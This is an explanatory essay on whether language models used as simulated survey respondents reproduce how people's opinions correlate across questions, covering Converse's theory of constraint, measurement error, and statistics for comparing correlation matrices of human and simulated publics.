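# Do language models capture how people's values hang together across questions?

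## What does it mean for a person's values to hang together?

People's opinions come in partly predictable combinations. Someone in the United States who wants the government to act on climate change will probably also say that more guns are bad for society, although plenty of people hold one of these views without the other. Political scientists have studied such links since at least the 1960s. They now matter for AI too, because researchers and companies use language models (the programs behind chatbots) to answer surveys in people's place, and developers want these models to represent what people value. A model can match the public on every question and still combine the answers in ways the public does not.

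Suppose the 100 residents of a town vote on two proposals, one to close the main street to cars and one to spend more on the library. Each proposal gets 50 votes. The same 50 people could have voted for both, or a different 50 could have voted for each.

| | Yes to both | Street only | Library only | No to both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched town | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| In-between town | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 0.4 |
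| Unlinked town | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If two yes/no questions each have 50% support and the answers are unrelated, the expected share of people saying yes to both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The correlation is then (share saying yes to both − 0.25) / 0.25, where the divisor is the largest value the difference can take. This gives 1 for the matched town, 0 for the unlinked one and 0.4 for the one in between. A town where everybody backed exactly one of the two proposals would score −1.

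A test that checks one question at a time cannot tell the towns apart, because each proposal has 50% support in both. Yet a candidate running on both proposals would have 50 full supporters in the matched town and 25 in the unlinked one.

A question's marginal distribution is the share of a population giving each answer to it. The correlation structure is the set of correlations between all pairs of questions. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 US adults about 64 statements, which gives 64 marginal distributions but 2,016 correlations. The correlation between the climate and gun statements above was 0.58. Most evaluations of language models have compared only marginal distributions, which Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, call "a low bar for success".

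### Values, attitudes and constraint

In psychology, a value is a broad goal that a person thinks is worth pursuing, such as security, tradition or the welfare of others. Schwartz (2022), known for an influential theory of ten basic values, stresses that values apply across situations and that people rank them. Two people who both value security and independence may disagree about which should give way. An attitude, such as support for a bigger police budget, is narrower. According to Albarracin (2021), the most conventional definition is Eagly and Chaiken's, which describes an attitude as a tendency to evaluate a particular thing favorably or unfavorably.

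Schwartz argues that attitudes go together partly because a few values, ranked by importance, underlie many of them. The values can also support or conflict with one another. Schwartz arranges ten values in a circle, with openness to change opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition) and self-enhancement opposite concern for others, because an act that serves one side tends to hinder the other.

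Political scientists call links of this kind constraint, which *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) defines as how well an observer could predict a person's other attitudes after learning one of them. In Converse's example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security is probably a conservative, and probably also opposes nationalizing industries and taxing high incomes steeply. Constraint comes in degrees, from absent in the unlinked town to complete in the matched one.

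Converse also described a dynamic form of constraint, which is whether a person who changed their mind on one issue would feel pressed to change it on another. Predictability across a population does not guarantee this. People who are pro-choice on abortion also tend to oppose the death penalty, but *How we connect our political beliefs* (Grossmann, 2022) introduces work by Mark Brandt, who finds that beliefs that go together in society need not be the ones individuals see as fitting together. A correlation between beliefs describes a population, though it is easily mistaken for a fact about a person's mind, and it can't be calculated from a single completed questionnaire.

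### Why opinions go together

Converse traced constraint to logical, psychological and social sources, and thought logic the least important of them and social life the most.

Logical constraint applies when a combination of views is impossible to satisfy. For example, nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a better-balanced budget. But the constraint affects only people who think about these ideas together. Converse noted that Americans who favored more welfare services tended to be the ones more insistent on tax cuts. Bringing ideas together can make people's views more consistent. In an experiment Converse describes, the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long student questionnaire without pointing out that they were connected. When the students filled it in again a week later, their answers had become more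 consistent.

Psychological constraint comes from a general outlook that makes separate attitudes feel like parts of one position. Converse called such outlooks "crowning postures" and gave the example of social Darwinism, where the premise that the fittest should survive ties together many specific opinions. The parts of such an outlook seem to the believer to follow from one another, but outsiders often guess them wrong. For example, the Shakers, a celibate religious community that wore plain dress and withdrew from the secular world, prized technical progress and invented a forerunner of the washing machine. An outsider might have expected them to distrust machinery, as the Amish do.

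Social constraint arises partly because people in the same position have similar interests and hear similar things. It also arises because most people get their wide-ranging sets of beliefs from others, in what Converse called "packages", and are told that people who hold one belief in the package also hold the others. They can therefore easily learn which beliefs go together without learning why. Converse expected that most Americans of the time had absorbed the idea that Communists are atheists, but that few could have explained the connection.

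The usual modern example is gun control and abortion in the United States. Conservatives there tend to favor strong restrictions on abortion and few on gun sales, though the two issues "have nothing in common on their face", as Ma and Powell put it. *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, by the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, includes claims about both issues in a list of nine political claims that seem logically independent, and reports survey data in which answers to such claims still correlate. Among 406 online participants, those who called illegal immigration a serious problem tended to reject stricter gun control (a correlation of −0.385). Joshi compares this with a correlation of around 0.4 between height and weight among male college students.

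Ordinary people's views on abortion and guns may be less closely linked than this well-known example suggests. The blog post *Attitudes toward abortion and gun laws are not well correlated* tabulates answers from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, and finds that opponents of abortion are only slightly more skeptical of gun permits. This is a rough check, but it fits Converse's view that politicians' opinions are more closely linked than voters' opinions.

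Scholars disagree about how much people take their combinations of positions from political elites. An essay from Heterodox Academy makes the strong claim that people first join a political tribe, then adopt its positions, and only afterwards find a principle that seems to unite them. Experimental evidence supports a milder claim. In *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022) reminded people of their ideological group's norms before asking for their policy preferences, and the answers conformed more closely to ideology. People can also take cues from groups other than parties. In *Social Groups as the Source of Political Belief Systems*, Elder and O'Brian find that many Americans know which social groups support a policy better than they know where the parties stand, and that knowing the groups' positions promotes coherent views.

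Party leaders seem to have built on an existing link between views on abortion and other issues, rather than creating it themselves. *Before Reagan* (O'Brian 2019) shows that by 1970, before the parties had taken opposing sides on abortion, ordinary voters who opposed it already leaned conservative on civil rights, Vietnam and feminism. Whatever their origin, such links are hard to work out just by thinking about the issues. One has to observe who holds which views. Text written by people contains many such observations, so a system trained on text could plausibly learn these links.

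### From a survey profile to a simulated public

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next in a passage. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, and further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. If the passage is a survey question with numbered options, the model assigns a probability to each number, and a researcher can record those probabilities or use them to draw an answer at random.

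In persona prompting, the researcher puts a description of a person, called a persona, before the question. A typical persona, from *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), begins "You are a 45-year-old White man". A persona may include only demographic facts and political party, or it may add values and a life story. Persona prompting is one way of steering a model, which means changing the values or viewpoint it expresses. Prompting does not change the model itself, whereas fine-tuning, the main alternative, trains it further on text from the relevant group.

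Researchers usually build a simulated public, also known as a silicon sample, by creating personas from the respondents to a real survey. Bang and colleagues write each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology into a prompt, then ask the model the survey's questions and record one answer to each. This produces a table with a row for each persona and a column for each question, like the human data, so the same statistics apply to both. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from one participant in the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. They compared each synthetic respondent's answers to 15 attitude questions with the participant's own.

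Suppose the real town in the vote example is the in-between one, with two parties of 50 members, one officially for both proposals and the other against both. A model plays all 100 residents. If every persona votes the party line, each proposal gets 50 votes and the correlation is 1. If the model ignores the personas and answers at random, each proposal still gets about 50 votes, but the correlation is near 0. Both simulations pass a question-by-question check, though neither matches the town's correlation. In practice, models tend to err toward the party line. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) reports this pattern, known as over-constraint, across 28 models.

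### What "capturing" could mean

A model might capture how people's values hang together by accurately describing which values tend to go together, by reproducing those links when it answers as many different people, or by showing them in the answers it gives as itself. A model that does one of these may not do the others.

A model that has learned how opinions are linked can use a person's answer to one question to predict their answer to another. Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one statement along with a person's answer to it, and asked how that person would answer a different statement. The model needs only to have learned which opinions tend to go together to do this, and doesn't have to role-play anyone.

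Reproducing the links is a test of the whole simulated public, and a model that uses them to make the best guess for each person can fail it by making them too strong. In the in-between town, 35 of the 50 people who want the street closed also want the library money. A forecaster who knows this can best predict each person's library vote by guessing yes for all 50 and no for everyone else. Each guess has a 70% chance of being right, the best possible with this information. But the correlation across all the guesses is 1, compared with 0.4 in the town. To simulate the town, the forecaster would have to make 15 people in each group vote the other way.

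The remaining sense concerns the answers a model gives without a persona. "Values of its own" here means stable patterns in those answers, and does not imply that the model cares about anything. Williams and colleagues mention a useful distinction from earlier research between political bias, which is favoring particular policies, and a political worldview, which is a consistent orientation across policy areas. Only a worldview involves links between answers. Converse's dynamic form of constraint is also relevant, since developers can change a model's answers on one subject and see whether its answers on others change.

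Survey researchers mostly need models to reproduce the links between answers. For example, an estimate of how many people want both lower taxes and stricter environmental rules depends directly on the correlation between the two views. Researchers and their clients use simulated publics to try out questionnaires, anticipate reactions to a message or compare market segments, and vendors already sell such samples. Suchecki and Florès warn that decisions about products and policies may come to be based on "answers that no one gave".

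All three senses matter to developers. A model meant to represent a diverse population has to preserve the combinations of views that people actually hold, including the unusual ones. A model meant to serve one user could use the links between values to infer much of what that person values from a few stated opinions. This lets it ask fewer questions, but it risks attributing a whole set of values to the user based on one opinion. A developer who retrains a model to give more weight to tradition, for example, needs to know what else will change as a result.

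## How tightly do real people's opinions fit together?

Most people's opinions on different political issues are only weakly linked, at least as surveys measure them. The classic evidence comes from Converse's 1964 study of the American public. Political scientists have argued ever since about whether people's opinions really are so weakly linked or survey questions just measure them poorly.

### Converse's evidence

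Converse started with long interviews from 1956, in which a national sample of Americans discussed the parties and candidates in their own words. He sorted people into five levels by what they relied on to judge politics.

| Level | Basis for judging parties and candidates | Share of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Ideologue | An abstract yardstick, almost always liberal versus conservative | 2.5% |
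| Near-ideologue | The same yardstick, but used in passing or with doubtful understanding | 9% |
| Group interest | Which social groups a party would help or hurt | 42% |
| Nature of the times | War, peace, prosperity or one narrow policy | 24% |
| No issue content | Party loyalty, a candidate's personality, or nothing much | 22.5% |

One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich. But he told an interviewer he felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. His beliefs about Socialists, workers and the rich fitted together tightly, but his views on policy didn't fit with them.

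People who can't describe an ideology might still hold attitudes that follow one. To check this, Converse compared how candidates for the US Congress and a cross-section of the electorate answered similar policy questions in 1958.

| Average strength of association | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
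| Between an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

On average, a domestic and a foreign issue were about as closely linked among the candidates as two domestic issues were among the public. Converse measured these links with a statistic called gamma, which is usually higher than an ordinary correlation. For the in-between town in the voting example, where the correlation was 0.4, gamma is (35 × 35 − 15 × 15) / (35 × 35 + 15 × 15), or 0.69. The public's links were therefore probably even weaker than they look in the table.

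Some pairs of opinions were also related in opposite directions among candidates and voters. Candidates who favored federal aid to education tended to favor an active role for the country abroad, since both were liberal positions at the time. Voters who favored federal aid tended to be less supportive of an active role abroad, so assuming they followed the candidates' pattern would have been less accurate than assuming no connection.

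Race was an exception. Converse asked the public about desegregating schools and about fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, and the two answers had an association of 0.57, higher than for any pair of issues in the main comparison. Among candidates, a similar pair had an association of only 0.31. Converse argued that most voters answered both questions according to how they felt about Black Americans, whereas politicians also had views on the proper role of the federal government. The comparison is imperfect because the candidates' school question was about federal aid to segregated schools. Still, it suggests that ordinary people's opinions can be tightly linked when the questions involve the same familiar group.

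### Opinions that change between interviews

Opinions can correlate weakly across a population even if each person's views are organized, because each person might combine opinions in a stable but unusual way. If so, people should at least give the same answers when an interviewer repeats the questions later.

Converse used interviews with the same people, repeated about every two years over four years. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. From congressional voting records, Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

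People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview should have predicted the third better. Converse therefore proposed that some people have a fixed opinion on an issue while everyone else answers as though flipping a coin. If a share *p* of people have fixed opinions, the share taking the same side twice is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *p* = 0.3, so 30 people in 100 would have a fixed opinion. A quarter of the other 70 would choose the same side in all three interviews by chance, so a person who answers consistently may still have no real opinion.

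This model fitted the answers almost perfectly for one question, which asked whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. It fitted the other issues less well, and Converse suspected that a small third group had really changed their minds on those. Researchers came to call the answers of people without a real opinion non-attitudes.

Converse concluded that each issue has its own "issue public", the people who have actually formed a view on it, so one person might care about race and their neighbor about foreign aid. None of the eight issue publics in the study clearly included a majority of voters, and the smallest included less than 20%. Among people who belonged to the issue publics for both issues in a pair, the correlations looked more like those of the candidates. A weak average correlation can therefore result from combining people whose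 views are linked with people who have no view on one of the issues.

### How much of this is measurement error?

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalyzed Converse's data and concluded that vague questions caused nearly all of the inconsistency. In Achen's model, each person has a true opinion, but vague questions and response options add random error to each answer. The model also explains why the first interview predicted the third as well as the second did, since all three measure the same unchanging opinion with random error. Achen also pointed out that Converse had reworded the questions for the congressional candidates because they found the simple versions hard to answer, which makes the gap between candidates and voters harder to interpret.

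Converse and Achen can agree that most of the instability in people's answers is random. According to Zaller and Feldman (1992), surveys that interviewed people three or five times strongly suggest that almost none of it is systematic change of opinion. But Converse attributes the randomness to people who have no opinion, while Achen attributes it to everyone.

The evidence is mixed on whether some people's answers contain more error than others'. Achen found only slight differences between people. But *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (1991) reports that older people and those with less schooling gave the least reliable answers, and Converse found much more stable answers among people who had brought up a subject without prompting. Boutyline (2017), in *Theories and Methods for a Cognitive Macro-Sociology of Culture*, found that people on opposite sides of an issue rarely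 hold their positions equally stably, and that majority positions are usually more stable. Bang and colleagues, however, found no drop in reliability among weaker partisans. Achen was probably right that the questions add a lot of noise, but the amount also seems to depend on who is answering and whether they care about the issue.

Noise weakens correlations by a predictable amount. A question's reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from people's true opinions. If the errors on two questions are random and unrelated, they don't affect how much the answers vary together. They do make each set of answers vary more on its own, and a correlation divides the shared variation by the individual variation. This gives:

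observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

For example, if the true correlation is 0.5 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25, half the true value.

Researchers often estimate reliability by asking the same people the same question twice and correlating their answers. Bang and colleagues note that this test-retest correlation is a lower bound on people's reliability, because some people really change their minds between surveys. Correcting a correlation with a reliability estimate that is too low overstates the true correlation. Reliability estimates also vary. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* attributes 76% of the variation in answers to issue questions to real differences in opinion and 23% to random error. If two questions each had a reliability of 0.76, a true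 correlation of 0.5 between them would appear as 0.38.

Averaging several questions also reduces noise, since random errors partly cancel out. If *k* questions all measure the same opinion and each has reliability *r*, their average has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The table shows the effect of averaging when the true correlation between two opinions is 0.5 and every question has a reliability of 0.5.

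| Questions averaged for each opinion | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

*The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) averaged Americans' answers to many survey questions on the same broad area, such as the government's role in the economy. Measured this way, preferences were far more stable and better organized than single answers suggest. With enough questions, they were nearly as stable as party identification.

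However, averaging removes people's opinions about specific questions along with the noise. Someone may want a bigger role for government in general but dislike food stamps, and an average over many economic questions hides this. Suppose that 40% of the variation in each answer comes from a broad outlook, 30% from a stable opinion about that specific question and 30% from noise. If people's outlooks in two areas correlate at 0.5, single answers from the two areas will correlate at 0.20, or at 0.29 without noise. Ten-question averages will correlate at 0.43, which is close to the correlation between broad outlooks but too high for any two specific opinions.

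### Sorting without constraint

American politicians moved much further apart after Converse wrote, which might have made voters' opinions fit together more tightly. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) tested this in *Partisans without Constraint*, using data from 1972 to 2004 from the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys. They estimated how strongly answers to 47 political questions correlated with each other, with party identification and with describing oneself as liberal or conservative.

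| | Average correlation | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Issue with another issue | 0.15 | +0.02 |
| Issue with party identification | 0.17 | +0.05 |
| Issue with liberal or conservative label | 0.22 | +0.04 |

People got better at matching their party to their opinions, but their opinions on different issues became only slightly more linked. Baldassarri and Gelman argue that the parties became easier to tell apart, so voters with the same views as before more often chose the party that fit those views. In 2004, 85% of Republicans either didn't call themselves conservative or took a non-conservative position on at least one of abortion, affirmative action and health insurance. Almost 90% of Democrats either didn't call themselves liberal or took a non-liberal position on at least one of those issues.

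Opinions can line up with party without lining up much with each other. If two issues are linked only through party, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with party. So if each issue's correlation with party rises from 0.10 to 0.25, roughly the change over these three decades, the correlation between the issues rises only from 0.01 to about 0.06.

Correlations also vary widely around the average of 0.15, and a few pairs of opinions are strongly linked even though most are not. Issues in the same domain, such as two economic questions, correlated at 0.23 on average, compared with 0.12 for issues in different domains. Correlations between foreign policy questions were close to zero. In Ma and Powell's more recent and much smaller online survey, which covered subjects well beyond party politics, correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76.

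Correcting for noise raises the average correlation from 0.15 to only about 0.20 if the questions have a reliability of 0.76, and to 0.30 if their reliability is 0.5. So the measurement-error critics are right that surveys understate constraint, but knowing an average person's opinion on one issue still wouldn't help much in predicting their opinion on another.

### People who follow politics

Baldassarri and Gelman found that opinions were more strongly correlated among people who were interested in politics, politically active or college-educated. Between 1972 and 2004, the richest third of Americans became more consistent in their opinions on civil rights and moral issues, while the poorest third changed much less.

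In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), Zaller proposed an influential explanation, the Receive-Accept-Sample model. People who follow politics receive more messages from politicians and commentators, and they can tell which come from their own side, so they mostly accept those and reject the others. When they answer a survey question, they draw on whatever comes to mind, and most of it points the same way. People who rarely follow politics have absorbed a few arguments from each side, so their answers depend on which ones come to mind that day. On this view, an unstable answer can come from mixed feelings rather than from having no opinion or misunderstanding the question.

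Zaller has since defended the model but written that the book overemphasized opinions that political elites produce. It left out opinions that elites can't easily shape, including those of Converse's group-interest voters and issue publics. Someone with little interest in politics might still have one or two firm views unrelated to party, so a persona simulating that person shouldn't simply be a weaker partisan.

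### Do people share one structure?

A population can also show a weak correlation overall because strong correlations within its subgroups run in opposite directions. If views on taxes and abortion correlate at 0.5 in one half of a population and −0.5 in the other, and the halves are otherwise alike, the overall correlation is zero.

Baldassarri and Goldberg (2014), in *Neither Ideologues nor Agnostics*, argued that US voters fall into three groups that differ in how their opinions fit together. Ideologues hold views that line up on a single scale from liberal to conservative. Alternatives combine economic conservatism with liberal views on moral issues, or the reverse. Agnostics hold views that are only weakly linked.

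Boutyline and Stephen Vaisey came to a different conclusion using belief networks, in which each opinion is a point and correlations connect the points. In data from the 2000 election survey, political identity was the most central point. They also compared 44 demographic groups and found that some groups' opinions were much better organized than others', but always in the same liberal-conservative pattern.

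The number of groups may also depend on the method. Baldassarri and Goldberg used relational class analysis, which groups people whose answers are related in similar ways. Boutyline developed a modified version that was more accurate in simulations, and in a survey of musical tastes it found four groups instead of the original's three. There is good evidence that groups differ in how strongly their opinions are linked, but it is much less certain that large groups of Americans link them in opposite ways.

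The structure can also change over time. DellaPosta (2020), in *Pluralistic Collapse*, argued that Baldassarri and Gelman had missed a rise in constraint by choosing only questions that were already political. DellaPosta analyzed opinion questions on any subject from 44 years of the General Social Survey, up to 2016, and found that beliefs had merged into fewer and larger clusters. Growing loyalty to parties and ideological labels explained only part of this trend. DellaPosta compared it to an oil spill, with political divisions spreading into subjects that used to be separate. Earlier work by DellaPosta and colleagues had found that musical taste and belief in astrology correlated with political views.

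These findings are compatible with Baldassarri and Gelman's, because the average correlation between political issues can stay almost flat while politics becomes linked to more things outside it. But the findings mean that a benchmark from the 1970s could be wrong for the 2020s, and that the result depends on which questions a researcher includes.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz's theory, which covers values rather than political issues, predicts a pattern of correlations. It arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other. The order is roughly self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a position), benevolence and universalism.

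If the theory is right, people who prioritize security should also tend to prioritize conformity and give low priority to self-direction. Correlations between values should fall steadily with distance around the circle, from neighbors to opposites. Anything else that correlates with values should follow the same pattern. If support for immigration goes with universalism, for example, its correlations with the other values should fall toward the opposite side of the circle and then rise again.

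Raw ratings often hide this pattern, because some people rate almost every value as important and others rate everything lower. This pushes all the correlations up, including those between opposites. Researchers therefore usually subtract each person's average rating, which leaves only their priorities. This adjustment creates some negative correlations by itself, because each person's ten adjusted scores must add up to zero. If the values vary equally, the 45 correlations between them must average −1/9, or about −0.11. A negative correlation between two values is therefore weak evidence for the theory, and the order in which the correlations rise and fall is better evidence.

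Schwartz and collaborators have tested the circle on samples from more than 80 countries. The two main oppositions, between openness to change and conservation and between self-enhancement and concern for others, appear in most of them. But neighboring values often merge or change places, partly because of chance variation between samples, and the oppositions tend to be sharper in economically more developed societies. The circle is therefore a good guide to which values conflict in almost any country, but not to the exact correlations in a particular one.

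### What a model would have to match

Simulated respondents usually answer each question once, so the fairest comparison is with single human answers. Answers on two randomly chosen American political issues should then correlate at about 0.15, or perhaps 0.2 to 0.3 if the model reproduces human-like opinions without the noise in people's answers. A few pairs of issues should correlate much more strongly, especially those about the same subject or social group.

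A simulated public could match the average strength of the links between people's opinions but miss how that strength varies. The links should be stronger for a retired activist than for someone who never reads the news, and they should differ between countries and decades as they do in surveys. Each simulated person should also give mostly the same answers if asked again ten days later, because random answers would also be weakly correlated but wouldn't reflect any opinions.

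## How is a model's pattern of answers compared with people's?

Besides comparing marginal distributions, researchers test simulated publics by checking whether an experiment has the same effect on them as on real people, or by counting how many individual answers a model predicts correctly. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) review these methods in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, and none of the methods covers how answers to different questions go together. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, lists 25 studies that used standard surveys to examine language models' values, and knew of none that had considered such correlations. One exception, mentioned by Bang and colleagues, is a 2024 study in which Moon and colleagues measured the error in the correlations between answers from personas with life stories.

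To compare whole patterns, researchers first put the correlations in a matrix, a table with one row and one column for each question. Suppose a survey asks people whether they want higher taxes on the rich, more public housing and more immigration, and the answers give this matrix:

| | Taxes | Housing | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Housing | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Immigration | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

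The diagonal contains only ones, because every question correlates perfectly with itself. Each other correlation appears twice, so there are three to compare. Now suppose three simulated publics answer the same questions, and each matches people's marginal distributions exactly.

| | Taxes and housing | Taxes and immigration | Housing and immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
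| Doubled public | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Swapped public | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Unlinked public | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The doubled public has the right links but exaggerates them. The swapped public has links of the right strength between the wrong questions.

### Comparing two matrices entry by entry

The pattern correlation measures whether the same pairs of questions have the stronger links in both matrices. It is the correlation between the list of human correlations and the list of simulated ones, with the question pairs in the same order. The doubled public scores a perfect 1, because doubling every number leaves their relative sizes unchanged. The swapped public scores −0.93. The unlinked public has no score, because correlation is undefined for a list of identical numbers.

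This score depends partly on how the researcher words the questions. If the survey had asked about less immigration instead of more, two of the three correlations in each public would change sign. The swapped public's score would then rise from −0.93 to 0.84, although nobody's opinions had changed. This happens because the score is itself a correlation, so it subtracts the average from each list of correlations before comparing them. Cosine similarity skips that step and gives the swapped public 0.57 with either wording. In a long questionnaire with statements worded in both directions, the average correlation is usually near zero, so the two scores are nearly equal.

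The root mean square error (RMSE) measures how far a model's correlations are from people's. For the doubled public, the differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Their squares average 0.07, and the square root of that is 0.26. The unlinked public has differences of the same size in the other direction, so it also scores 0.26. The swapped public scores 0.24, slightly better than the doubled one. RMSE therefore doesn't show whether the links are too strong, too weak or in the wrong places.

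The Frobenius distance adds up the squared differences over the whole matrix, counting each pair twice, and takes the square root. For the doubled public this is √(2 × 0.21), or 0.65. With *k* questions, the Frobenius distance is the RMSE multiplied by √(*k*(*k* − 1)), so it grows with the number of questions unless the researcher rescales it.

### Measuring how strongly everything is linked

Researchers can also summarize each matrix's overall strength as a single number and compare the numbers. One such number is the first principal component's share of the total variance. This component is the weighted sum of people's answers that varies the most (with squared weights that add up to 1), and in a political survey it often resembles a left-right scale. If each question has a variance of 1, the total for the three questions is 3. The first component of the human matrix has a variance of 1.49,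 or 50% of the total, and the other two have variances of 0.92 and 0.59. In the doubled public, the first component's share is 66%. Three unrelated questions would give a share of 33% and fifty would give 2%, so shares from questionnaires of different lengths aren't comparable.

A second approach uses the determinant of the matrix, which for three questions with correlations *a*, *b* and *c* is

determinant = 1 + 2*abc* − *a*² − *b*² − *c*²

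The determinant is 0.81 for the human matrix and 0.29 for the doubled public. If each respondent is a point in space, with one coordinate for each answer, the determinant is related to the volume the cloud of points fills, as Tulane University's *The Inverted Correlation Matrix* explains. It is 1 only when every correlation is zero, and it shrinks as correlations between the answers flatten the cloud.

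*Descriptive measures of multivariate scatter and linear dependence* (Peña and Rodríguez, 2003) introduced effective dependence, a measure meant for comparing groups with different numbers of variables. Barrie and Cerina used it, alongside the first component's share, to measure constraint. One way to rescale the determinant for this purpose is to raise it to the power 1/(*k* − 1) and subtract the result from 1. With two questions, this gives the squared correlation. In the example, it gives 0.10 for people and 0.46 for the doubled public.

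Measures based on the determinant are very sensitive to near-duplicate questions. For example, a coefficient proposed in *A New Multiple Correlation Coefficient without Specifying the Dependent Variable* (2025) reaches its maximum of 1 whenever one variable is an exact combination of the others. If two of ten questions always got identical answers and the other eight were unrelated to anything, the determinant would be 0, the same value as if all ten always got identical answers.

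The participation ratio is less sensitive to this. It estimates the number of effective dimensions, which Del Giudice (2020) describes as an equivalent number of dimensions that summarizes the structure of a set of variables. The formula is

participation ratio = (sum of the component variances)² / (sum of their squares)

For people in the example, the number of dimensions is 3² / (1.49² + 0.92² + 0.59²), or 2.6. For the doubled public, it is 1.9. Ten questions would have 8.3 dimensions if two of them got identical answers and the rest were unrelated, compared with 10 if all were unrelated.

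The participation ratio can also be written as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × the average squared correlation), so it measures typical correlation strength. It can't show whether the links form one big cluster or several small ones. For their 15 questions, Suchecki and Florès found 9.67 dimensions among real Europeans, 5.03 among respondents simulated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 5.31 among those simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. These figures imply a typical (root mean square) correlation of about 0.20 among people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

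The table collects the results for the invented publics.

| | Pattern correlation | RMSE | Frobenius distance | First component's share | Determinant | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.81 | 2.6 |
| Doubled public | 1 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 66% | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| Swapped public | −0.93 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.81 | 2.6 |
| Unlinked public | None | 0.26 | 0.65 | 33% | 1 | 3 |

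The last three columns are identical for people and the swapped public because these measures don't depend on which questions the links connect. The pattern correlation does depend on this, but it can't be used to tell the doubled public from people. A researcher therefore needs at least one measure of pattern and one of strength.

### What a correlation matrix leaves out

Correlations don't measure how widely people's answers vary. If every simulated person's answers moved halfway toward the average, the correlations would stay the same. In practice, models can differ in the spread of their answers even when the links between answers look similar. Suchecki and Florès found that Gemini and GPT-5-mini had almost the same number of effective dimensions, but Gemini's answers had 87% of the human variance and GPT-5-mini's only 62%. *Public Ideological Polarization* (2025), which studies the General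 Social Survey, uses covariances, which reflect both the spread and the links. It then calculates how much of any change in polarization comes from greater disagreement on individual issues and how much from stronger correlations between them.

A matrix also covers only pairs of questions, so two publics with the same matrix can still contain different combinations of three or more answers. Suchecki and Florès describe a measure by Kumagae and Kaneko, the respondent coverage gap, that uses each person's full set of answers. For each real person, it finds the simulated person with the most similar answers and compares the distance between them with the distances between real people. In two US surveys, all six models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested left some real people without a close match. In their main settings, the models did worse than artificial respondents who answered each question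 independently of the others. Independent answers lack realistic links but produce unusual combinations of views, which may be why they covered more people.

Finally, researchers have to measure test-retest reliability separately, since a matrix comes from a single round of answers.

### What counts as a good score?

A pattern correlation of 0.8 might be excellent or mediocre, depending on what real data would score, so researchers calculate a floor and a ceiling.

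The floor comes from shuffling the answers to each question among the respondents. This keeps each question's distribution of answers the same but removes the links between questions, so the pattern correlation should be close to zero. RMSE behaves differently because shuffled answers still correlate a little by chance. With *n* respondents, unrelated answers have a typical correlation of about 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.1 for 100 respondents and 0.33 for ten. Answers from small samples therefore look more tightly linked than they are.

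To set a ceiling on how closely a model should be expected to match people, researchers split the human sample into two random halves and compare the halves' matrices. These won't match perfectly, even though the people come from the same population. Each half needs to be about as large as the simulated sample, because smaller samples are noisier.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) shows how much sample size matters. The researchers used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about work and organizational change. They gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 of these employees and compared the models' pattern of answers with the human one.

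| Source of the answers | Pattern correlation with the human survey |
|---|---|
| Answers drawn independently for each question | 0.01 |
| A held-out group of 53 employees | 0.76 |
| Statistical model based on the other 163 employees | 0.81 |
| Best language model | 0.81 |
| Real answers of the 100 simulated employees | 0.92 |

The independent answers matched the distribution of answers to each question almost perfectly, scoring 0.997 out of 1, but had essentially none of the right pattern across questions. The 53 real employees scored low because the group is so small, so the best language model's higher score doesn't show that it did better. The 100 real employees are a fairer comparison, though their score is slightly inflated because they were also part of the survey they were compared with.

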